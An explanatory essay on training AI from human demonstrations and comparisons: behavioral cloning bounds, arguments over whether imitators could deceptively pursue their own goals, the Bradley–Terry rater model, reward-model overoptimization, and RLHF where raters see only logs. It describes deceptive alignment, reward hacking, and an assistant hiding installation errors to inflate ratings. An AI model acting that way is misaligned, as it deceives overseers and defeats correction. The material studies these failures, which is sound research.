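- training uses the logarithmic objective above, instead of just counting wrong actions;
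- the total score for the task stays within a fixed range, however long the task is;
- the set of candidate policies is not too complex, which in practice means that the same network handles every step.

For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the clone's expected shortfall is then at most about

R · log|Π| / n

where R is the range of the total score, |Π| the number of candidate policies, and n the number of demonstrations. The older bound had an extra factor for the task's length.

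The arithmetic of compounding slips doesn't apply to the proof because the slip rate isn't fixed. A longer demonstration contains more evidence about the same policy, so the network learns to slip less often. If demonstrations of 100 steps halve the slip rate to 1 percent, the chance of a run without slips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, almost the same as before. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results for generating text were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, consulting the demonstrator during training can't improve on cloning.

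These conditions are hard to meet when the demonstrator is a person. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and for such demonstrators the quadratic growth returns if the score can grow with each step, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A network is also unlikely to be able to represent a person's policy exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues found that compounding error returns in this case. Even when the network can represent a policy close to the demonstrator's, the usual training may choose one whose squared distance from the demonstrator's grows in proportion to the length of the text. They proved that no objective that adds up errors token by token can avoid this in general. Another method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

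### Matching the result without copying the person

Cloning aims to reproduce all of a demonstrator's habits, but often only some of them matter. A math problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording and layout, and a student needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can do nearly as well as the demonstrator even where cloning is impossible. The key assumption is that the true reward function, which determines which answers are correct, belongs to a known and limited set of candidates, and the proof assumes nothing about the demonstrator's habits.

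In the simplest case, every answer is correct, so any learner succeeds without seeing an example. But if there are infinitely many questions and the demonstrator picks arbitrarily among the correct answers to each, no amount of data will let a clone predict the picks on new questions.

Fitting the demonstrator's behavior can also lead to wrong answers. Suppose a clerk always fills in forms in metric units, and we don't know whether the office accepts only metric or also accepts feet and inches. Both rules are consistent with the clerk's forms. A learner that may adopt any policy allowed by either rule could fill in the next form in feet, which would be wrong if the office accepts only metric. A cautious learner would use metric, which is right under both rules.

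Joshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that applies this idea to many rules at once. Each candidate rule starts with the same weight, and the learner gives the answer that the largest total weight of rules accepts. It then sees the demonstrator's answer, drops every rule that rejects that answer, and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer. If the demonstrator is always right, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidate rules, however many questions it answers. With a million rules, that is at most 19 mistakes. A gentler version handles demonstrators who are sometimes wrong.

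Joshi and colleagues distinguish this approach from IRL because the learner never identifies the true rule. The approach isn't practical yet, since a direct implementation must store a weight for every rule, and a neural network has far too many possible settings for that. It also requires someone to supply a set of rules that contains the true one, which is plausible for math but much less so for questions of taste or ethics.

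### Would a very good imitation of people be dangerous?

An accurate clone of a person must reproduce how that person plans. Researchers disagree about whether this makes very capable imitators dangerous. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that it probably does not, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. On this argument, a system that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training strongly penalizes imitations that are easy to tell from the person they copy.

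Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must be able to reason that way itself. The worry is that this internal planner will conclude that gaining control over people is the best way to reach its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitation requires human planning, which is usually good but a bit lazy, rather than ruthless planning. They add that a planner only outputs a plan, so simulating someone planning to build computers produces no computers unless something carries out the plan. A clone that does act, such as by sending emails, sends the ones it predicts the person would send.

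Another argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A network might develop a planner with its own goals, which imitates people well during training to avoid being changed and pursues its goals afterward. Cohen and Hutter have two objections. First, the planner would need to believe that it lives in a world that continues after training, and predicting human actions doesn't require that belief. Second, the network would also need a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only job would be to approve that part's output. A part that always approved would do this equally well, so further training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this second objection is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

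*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* opens with an argument that relies on what people have done so far. That argument seems weaker to me than the paper's objections to deceptive alignment. After Vasco Grilo posted the paper on a discussion forum in April 2024, one commenter pointed out that no human has ever been able to take total control, so we have no evidence of what people would do with that ability. The commenter agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they won't be powerful enough. Another noted that some people do want mass death, and that a system could imitate them.

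*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that developers can't be sure a language model will always imitate a benevolent person, because it learns from a huge variety of people and the text it receives determines which kind it imitates. The model may also exceed any single human, because it draws on the knowledge of many people and can work faster, use software tools and run as many copies at once. The main question is therefore whether a system with abilities that no human has had would still behave like a human. Cohen and Hutter's case is strongest for systems that stay close to the situations in their training data.

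*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2022) studies a more cautious imitator, which asks the demonstrator for help when unsure. The paper proves a limit on how likely any event can become with the imitator in charge if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The requests for help also quickly become rare.

None of this shows that today's language models are safe, since developers train them with reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. The usual safeguard is RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced system when the original model only predicts what a trusted person would do. A good predictor gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it can't rule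 out surprises, and a system seeking reward can exploit those actions.

### Removing the explicit model enlarges the learned one

Removing the explicit human model from inverse reinforcement learning leaves behavioral cloning. The demonstrations still provide a training signal, and enough of them determine the demonstrator's policy. Behavioral cloning can therefore still get a task done, but it does not infer what the demonstrator wants.

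Behavioral cloning doesn't infer a goal, but it still needs a learned model of the human, because that model is the policy. The model also has to contain more than Boltzmann rationality, which has a single parameter, β, because it has to predict the person's actions in every situation it will face, including unusual ones. Iterated amplification uses this kind of copying on a person who splits questions into parts.

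Developers can replace the human demonstrator with another model, for example by training a small language model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then imitates the larger one, and if the larger one learned from human writing, the small one learns human habits indirectly.

Developers also have to decide whose behavior to copy. When they fine-tune a model on expert answers, they have judged those answers to be good, but the training objective measures only how well the model predicts them. If the experts share a misconception, the model gets a better training score for repeating it.

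## Learning from comparisons: the Bradley–Terry model of raters

Few people could operate a simulated robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Comparisons require less skill than demonstrations, so developers can collect them for tasks that people can judge but not perform. To train on these comparisons, developers need a model of how a rater's choice depends on the quality of the two options. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

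### Boltzmann rationality with two options

A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times β. A rater who compares answers A and B has only two options, so

P(A over B) = exp( β·r(A) ) / [ exp( β·r(A) ) + exp( β·r(B) ) ]

where r is an answer's hidden score. Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

P(A over B) = 1 / [ 1 + exp( −β·(r(A) − r(B)) ) ] = σ( β·(r(A) − r(B)) )

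The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Setting β = 1 only fixes the unit of the scores, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

We can also derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's score plus random noise and picks the answer with the higher noisy score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry model when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution.

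During training, a network assigns the scores. For each verdict, in which a rater chose answer y⁺ over answer y⁻, it incurs the loss

loss = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

If the network scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the network scored the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scored it 2 points lower. Developers adjust the network to minimize the average loss. If 70 percent of raters prefer one answer, the average loss is smallest when the network scores that answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other, the same gap as for the doughnut and the salad.

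As in IRL, only differences between scores matter. Raters also compare only answers to the same question, so their comparisons can't show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good tax calculation.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the formula into modern reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players without using the tasks' own reward functions. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, marked a tie, or said they couldn't compare the two. A network learned to give a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of these rewards. In training, a tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers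 discarded the pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward function. Atari was harder, and training with human labels there often worked about as well as training with 40 percent fewer labels from a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

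"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores when a simulated rater supplied both without error, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula in one respect. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, so that

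P(A over B) = 0.9 · σ( r(A) − r(B) ) + 0.05

Under the plain formula, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap between the scores grows, but people misclick at a fairly constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better. Suppose the network scores A 10 points above B and a contractor picks B by accident. The plain formula gives a loss of 10, which pulls the two scores strongly together. The adjusted formula, which assumes that raters choose at random 10 percent of the time, gives a loss of 3 and almost no pull. The 10 percent figure was not measured.

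### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model makes several claims about raters:

- Each answer has a single score, which stays the same whatever the rater compares it with.
- Only the difference between scores matters, so a rater who sees two excellent answers is as unsure as one who sees two terrible answers with the same gap.
- Preferences are transitive, and the odds multiply. If 70 percent of raters prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, then 84 percent must prefer A to C.
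- All raters have the same scores in mind and disagree only by chance.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, raters might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyzed what training finds when the assumptions fail. Training finds the scores that most closely predict how often raters chose each answer in a pair, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. Suppose each preference in the circle above holds 70 percent of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the answers get equal scores, and the model predicts an even split for every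 pair. If the developers never collect comparisons of C with A, the model fits the remaining data perfectly, but it predicts that 84 percent of raters would prefer A to C, when only 30 percent do. The choice of which pairs to show raters can therefore determine which answer gets the highest score.

### When raters want different things

Suppose that, compared with answer B, answer A makes 60 percent of raters better off by 1 and the other 40 percent worse off by 5. On average, people do better with B, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. But if all raters pick the answer that suits them, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the formula gives

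r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

So A scores higher, and the margin would be the same if the minority lost 500 instead of 5. At Ziegler and colleagues' drift penalty of 0.1, full optimization would multiply A's probability relative to B's by about 58 from its value before training.

Raters who chose less consistently would give a better result. If everyone chose according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, people with 1 to gain from A would pick it 73 percent of the time, and people with 5 to lose would almost never pick it. A would win 44 percent of comparisons, so the model would correctly score B higher, but only by 0.24, far short of B's true average advantage of 1.4. As in the doughnut example, comparisons carry information about the strength of a preference only when raters choose inconsistently.

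In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the rater's group in this example "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a verdict but isn't given to the network as input. The criterion a rater was using and the time of year are other examples. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most students gain slightly, but the few who needed the grant lose a great deal.

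Their main theorem shows that, if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, training on such raters produces scores that rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of votes against each of the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But A's average share is 60 percent, while B's is 70 percent because everyone prefers B to C, so B gets the highest score. If the data compared only A and B, A would score higher.

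Raters, like voters under the Borda count, can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average share would drop to 40 percent and A would win.

Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average value when hidden context amounts to independent noise that affects every answer in the same way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee this ranking in general. Fitting the average of raters' numerical scores would work in principle, if a given score meant the same thing for every rater. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that the best target for a single policy serving several types of user is the average reward across types, but that learning this average takes additional information about the raters.

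It is less clear that developers should always want the average. *The Sign Estimator* criticizes the standard approach for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a simple alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues agree that this weighting is harmful in the Pell Grant case, but add that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

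They propose detecting hidden context by learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Models that learned ranges showed much more unexplained variation in the mixed data than in either part alone. A standard model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, one of the models that learned ranges preferred the harmful answer for 13 percent of the jailbreaks. It judged helpfulness with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

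### Why more pairs don't reveal who disagrees

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proved that developers can't find the groups of raters in the data, and so can't treat each group separately, when each rater compares only one pair, however many raters there are. For example, if half of the raters like formal answers and half like casual ones equally strongly, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about formality.

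Offering a third option helps distinguish disagreement among raters from indifference. Suppose a formal, a neutral and a casual answer are worth 2, 0 and −2 to half of the raters and −2, 0 and 2 to the rest. By the Boltzmann formula, only 12 percent pick the neutral answer, compared with a third if all raters were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice from three options per rater is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, if the options vary enough and each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features. For data that records who made each choice, they also designed an algorithm that sorts raters into types, trains a model for each type, and combines the models so that the worst-off type loses as little as possible.

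Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider what an even split can mean when raters are anonymous and must pick one answer:

- Every rater is torn and would answer differently on another day.
- Half of the raters always prefer A, and half always prefer B.
- Every rater thinks that neither answer is better and picks one at random because the form requires it.

Developers could average out the noise if raters are torn, give different answers to groups that consistently disagree, and ask a further question if neither answer is better. But the verdicts are identical in all three cases, so developers can't work out which approach is right by analyzing them.

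Two changes to the questions can help developers pick the right response: asking the same person twice and letting raters decline to choose. If half of the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B, two different raters disagree half the time, but nobody disagrees with themselves. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the gap between the rate at which different raters disagree and the rate at which raters contradict themselves measures lasting disagreement exactly. In simulations, developers needed both changes to pick the right response reliably. The theory assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment, an assumption that would fail if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

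### What raters compare

The formula doesn't specify what the score measures. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters add up the reward within each clip. Their contractors seem to have judged differently in Enduro, a racing game that is hard to learn because a beginner rarely passes another car. The contractors tended to favor any progress toward passing one, which helped the system outperform one trained on the game's own score.

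Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, compare three accounts of what people judge. Each keeps the Bradley–Terry shape and changes only the quantity that goes into it. With α as a rationality parameter,

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ( α · (S₁ − S₂) )

where S is the sum over the clip, discounted by γ per step, of one of these quantities:

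- summed reward: r(s,a), the reward the system received at each moment;
- regret: A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − max_b Q*(s,b), which is zero for the best available action and negative for any other;
- belief: Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), the gain or loss from taking the action if the system afterward follows π, the policy that the rater expects of it, where V^π(s) is the value of simply following π from the start.

Suppose a rater watches a clip of a driver overtaking on a blind bend when nothing is coming. On the summed-reward account, the rater considers only the time saved. On the regret account, which W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2024, the rater also considers the crash that could have happened and what happens after the clip ends.

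The regret account assumes that the system will act perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two roads to the same place, a short one along a cliff and a long one inland. In an invented example, the cliff road saves 10 minutes and a fall counts as a loss of 1,000 minutes. A perfect driver should take the cliff road. A car that falls 2 percent of the time would lose 20 minutes on average to save 10, so it should go inland. A rater who imagines a perfect driver will teach that car to take the cliff road.

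Dandekar and colleagues conclude that raters should judge actions by what the system will be able to do after training, which is usually less than perfect. In their simulations, the system usually performed best when raters' beliefs about its abilities were closest to this ideal. In a study with human raters, giving people different impressions of the system's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. Raters' beliefs therefore affect their judgments, and developers can influence those beliefs through instructions.

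The choice of rater model matters because the same preference supports different conclusions under different models. If a rater prefers the inland clip, a summed-reward model may imply that the rater likes long drives, while a belief-based model may imply that the rater likes speed but doesn't trust the car.

### Discounting biased verdicts

Raters can also be confident and wrong. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because the first case is included in the second. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such judgments would score the wrong answer higher.

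*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes to give each comparison its own β. An AI judge reads the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias affected the choice. Then

β = σ( k · (θ − D) )

where θ is the level of suspicion at which discounting sets in and k controls how sharply it does so. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. With a tiny β, the choice barely affects the scores. The estimate depends on what the rater chose as well as on the question. A rater with statistical training who avoids the trap therefore keeps full influence.

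The researchers tested this on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and one with 30,000. They simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the variable β preferred the biased answer significantly less often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

These questions had correct answers, and the researchers used some of them to set k and θ. They needed 20 labeled examples of each bias to check the AI judge, and they reversed its estimates for any bias it consistently got backward. For questions of taste, nobody could supply such examples without first deciding which preferences count as mistakes. The method makes the model of raters more realistic, but it relies on the AI judge to recognize errors that the raters missed.

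### Changing or dropping the formula

Some researchers have made small changes to the Bradley–Terry model. *TODO*, for example, extends it to allow ties. Others have replaced it entirely. Direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model but still assumes Bradley–Terry choices.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Write z for the gap between the two answers' scores, as implied by how much training has raised or lowered their probabilities:

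z = λ · [ log( π(y⁺)/ρ(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/ρ(y⁻) ) ], loss = (z − 1)²

As before, π is the policy, ρ the original model and λ the strength of the drift penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite gap gives a probability of 1, so if all raters agree, training keeps pushing the answers apart. With the squared loss, training stops at a gap of 1. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap that minimizes the squared loss is 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for a 60 percent majority.

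IPO therefore needs no theory of why raters disagree. It still assumes that the share of votes is the right target, and it favors A in the 60–40 example. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version, in which each answer's target depends on its average chance of beating a set of other answers, which is a weighted Borda count.

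Nash learning from human feedback also drops the assumption that each answer has a score. A network learns to predict how often raters would prefer one answer to another. Two policies then play a game in which each proposes an answer, and each policy's payoff is the predicted share of raters who prefer its answer. Training looks for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. When preferences run in a circle, that policy gives each of the three answers equally often, whereas a system that maximizes a single score must treat one as best or be indifferent. When 60 percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, the policy always gives A, because a majority prefers A to each rival. Bradley–Terry training on the same raters put B first.

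Nash learning drops transitivity but keeps a learned human model, the network that predicts verdicts. It also assumes that winning votes is what matters. Horwitz and colleagues object that, on average, an answer that some people love and others hate looks the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. Their version also accounts for how much an answer's results vary. In their experiments, it improved safety without a statistically significant loss in how often raters' preferences favored it.

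Kahneman–Tversky optimization learns from raters' labels of single answers as good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons. Its training objective treats the two labels asymmetrically, following prospect theory, in which a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size. This replaces the Bradley–Terry model with another explicit model of human judgment that draws more on psychology. It also assumes that "good" means roughly the same thing to every rater. A strict rater and a lenient one may label the same answer differently even if they would agree on every comparison.

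### The formula can go, but some link must stay

Without the Bradley–Terry formula or a replacement, developers have a list of raters' choices but no way to train on it. They can see which of two answers won more votes, but they have no rule for how strongly to favor the winner, or for what to do about cycles (where raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A) and pairs that nobody compared.

The formula is easy to replace, however. If the noise in raters' perceptions follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel, a 60 percent majority corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, not 0.41, and A is still ahead. Pukdee and colleagues show that comparisons encode the proportion of verdicts for each pair, whatever process produced the verdicts. A network can learn these proportions without assumptions about the noise, as in Nash learning.

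Developers still have to choose how to turn the proportions into a training target. In the 60–40 example, a majority rule favors A, while the average benefit favors B. Which is right depends on how much a minority's strong interests should count against a majority's mild ones. More comparisons can't determine which response has the higher average benefit because, by Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem, the same verdicts are compatible with different averages. Developers could ask people how much they care, but would then have to assume how those reports relate to what people gain or lose.

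All of these rules also assume that a rater's choice is evidence that the chosen answer is better. Without this assumption, a 60 percent vote for A would be as good a reason to train toward B as toward A, since the raters could be like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that pursues the reverse of its reward function.

Developers sometimes make comparisons without raters, by drawing the winning answers from a strong source and the losing ones from a weak source. Pukdee and colleagues proved that such data always satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula if the two draws are independent. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the strong source is to produce it than the weak one. Nobody has compared the answers, so the score is only as good as the developers' judgment that the strong source is better.

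## Reward models as simulators of human raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a score for every answer a language model produces in training. People can't read that many answers, so a reward model scores them in the raters' place. The reward model can fail by mispredicting the raters or by correctly predicting their mistakes, and these two failures need different remedies.

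### From raters to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of RLHF that became standard. They began with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned only to continue text from the internet, and turned it into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
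2. The contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the imitator to score highly with the reward model, minus a penalty for drift.

The contractors influenced the third step only through the reward model, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as training a reward model "to mimic human ratings". Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

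*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes the true quality of an answer, the verdict of a rater with limited time, and the reward model's prediction of that verdict. Reinforcement learning raises the prediction, and developers hope the verdict and the quality will rise with it.

The human judgments used to train InstructGPT's reward model differed from what the researchers wanted, even before the model made any prediction errors. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers cared about most. The contractors also had to guess what the prompt writers meant.

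### How predictable are raters?

The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had labeled none of it agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth, to see whether a reward model learns more than the habits of particular people. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the held-out group 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers in the training groups.

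Disagreement among raters limits how well any model can predict their choices, which may be partly why those numbers look low. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, two raters agree about 73 percent of the time, and a model that always predicts the majority's choice is right 84 percent of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two raters still agree about 73 percent of the time, but no model can predict a single rater's choice more often than that. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether InstructGPT's reward model was close to the limit or well short of it.

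*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten language models on the public Anthropic comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The best reached 0.84 when also given each answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. These additions made the models better at predicting raters, but they made them better at recognizing good answers only if raters had good reasons for caring about those features.

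### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing an imperfect measure so hard that the measure keeps rising while real quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

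Tracking real quality during training would take a huge number of human labels. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked its answers with the gold one.

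Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · ( α − β·d )

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · ( α − β·log d )

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β sets how quickly further optimization does harm. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they tested it at n = 60,000.

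Larger reward models and more data made the decline less severe, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger language models did not overoptimize more than smaller ones. The usual penalty for drift had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Random error in the reward model can't explain why quality falls. If its score were the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, quality would keep rising, on average half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better among the answers that raters compared, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model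 beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Developers can reduce this problem by collecting comparisons of the new answers and retraining the reward model. If α and β stay the same in each round, splitting the total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4·β·d.

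*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much additional data helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

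In their theory, this is because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data don't show which of the other answers are good. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers is only about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above average. Letting the policy drift further than the data can support therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well as its square root, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues did not test this with human raters or full reinforcement learning.

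In both sets of experiments the gold model was right by definition, so the experiments measured only the reward model's errors in predicting its raters. Gao and colleagues point out that raters' own mistakes are another source of overoptimization, and they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't.

### When the prediction is right and the raters are wrong

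Suppose that 5 percent of a language model's answers have a flaw that raters can't see, and that these answers look best to raters, perhaps because an invented statistic makes them sound authoritative. Suppose also that the reward model predicts raters perfectly. If developers sample 10 answers and keep the top one, it will be flawed unless all 10 are sound, so the chance of a flawed answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

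The chance of at least one such answer among 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Rater approval rises with the number of answers. A larger reward model or more comparisons would not help.

Training on a flawed reward can make a rare bad answer the most likely one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two ordinary answers, each 49 percent likely before training, and a third that is 2 percent likely, has the lowest quality and gets the highest reward. The reward looks useful before training because it ranks the two ordinary answers correctly. But under the optimal policy, π ∝ ρ·exp(r/λ), the bad answer becomes more likely than the better ordinary one once its reward is higher by more than 3.2 times λ, since e^3.2 is about 49/2.

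Developers can tell the two failures apart by showing the optimized answers to raters. If raters reject answers that the reward model scored highly, the reward model mispredicted their judgment, and adding the new ratings to its training data should help. If raters approve of the answers, developers need a way to check the answers that doesn't rely on those raters' judgment.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

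*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who can't see everything a system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the rater reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the errors.

As an invented example, suppose a working package is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, a failed installation with visible errors is worth −5, and one with hidden errors is worth −6. If installation works half the time, an assistant that shows its errors averages 0.5, and one that hides them averages 0. But suppose a trusting rater thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that a silent log conceals a failure, and so values it at −0.6. To this rater, the assistant that hides errors seems to average 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, so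 training favors hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy leads raters to overestimate its performance.

Suspicious raters create a different problem. Suppose installation works only 10 percent of the time, so the assistant shouldn't try. A rater who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure values a silent log at −5.4. Trying openly averages 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.9, which looks better to the rater. Training then teaches the assistant to attempt installations that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the policy accepts a lower true reward to avoid being underestimated.

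"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) studies RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. It defines two faults a policy can have relative to another. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better while making raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, it performs worse while making raters underestimate it less. The paper proves that if the same events always look the same to raters, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes Boltzmann-rational raters who choose according to what they believe happened. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang et al. expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

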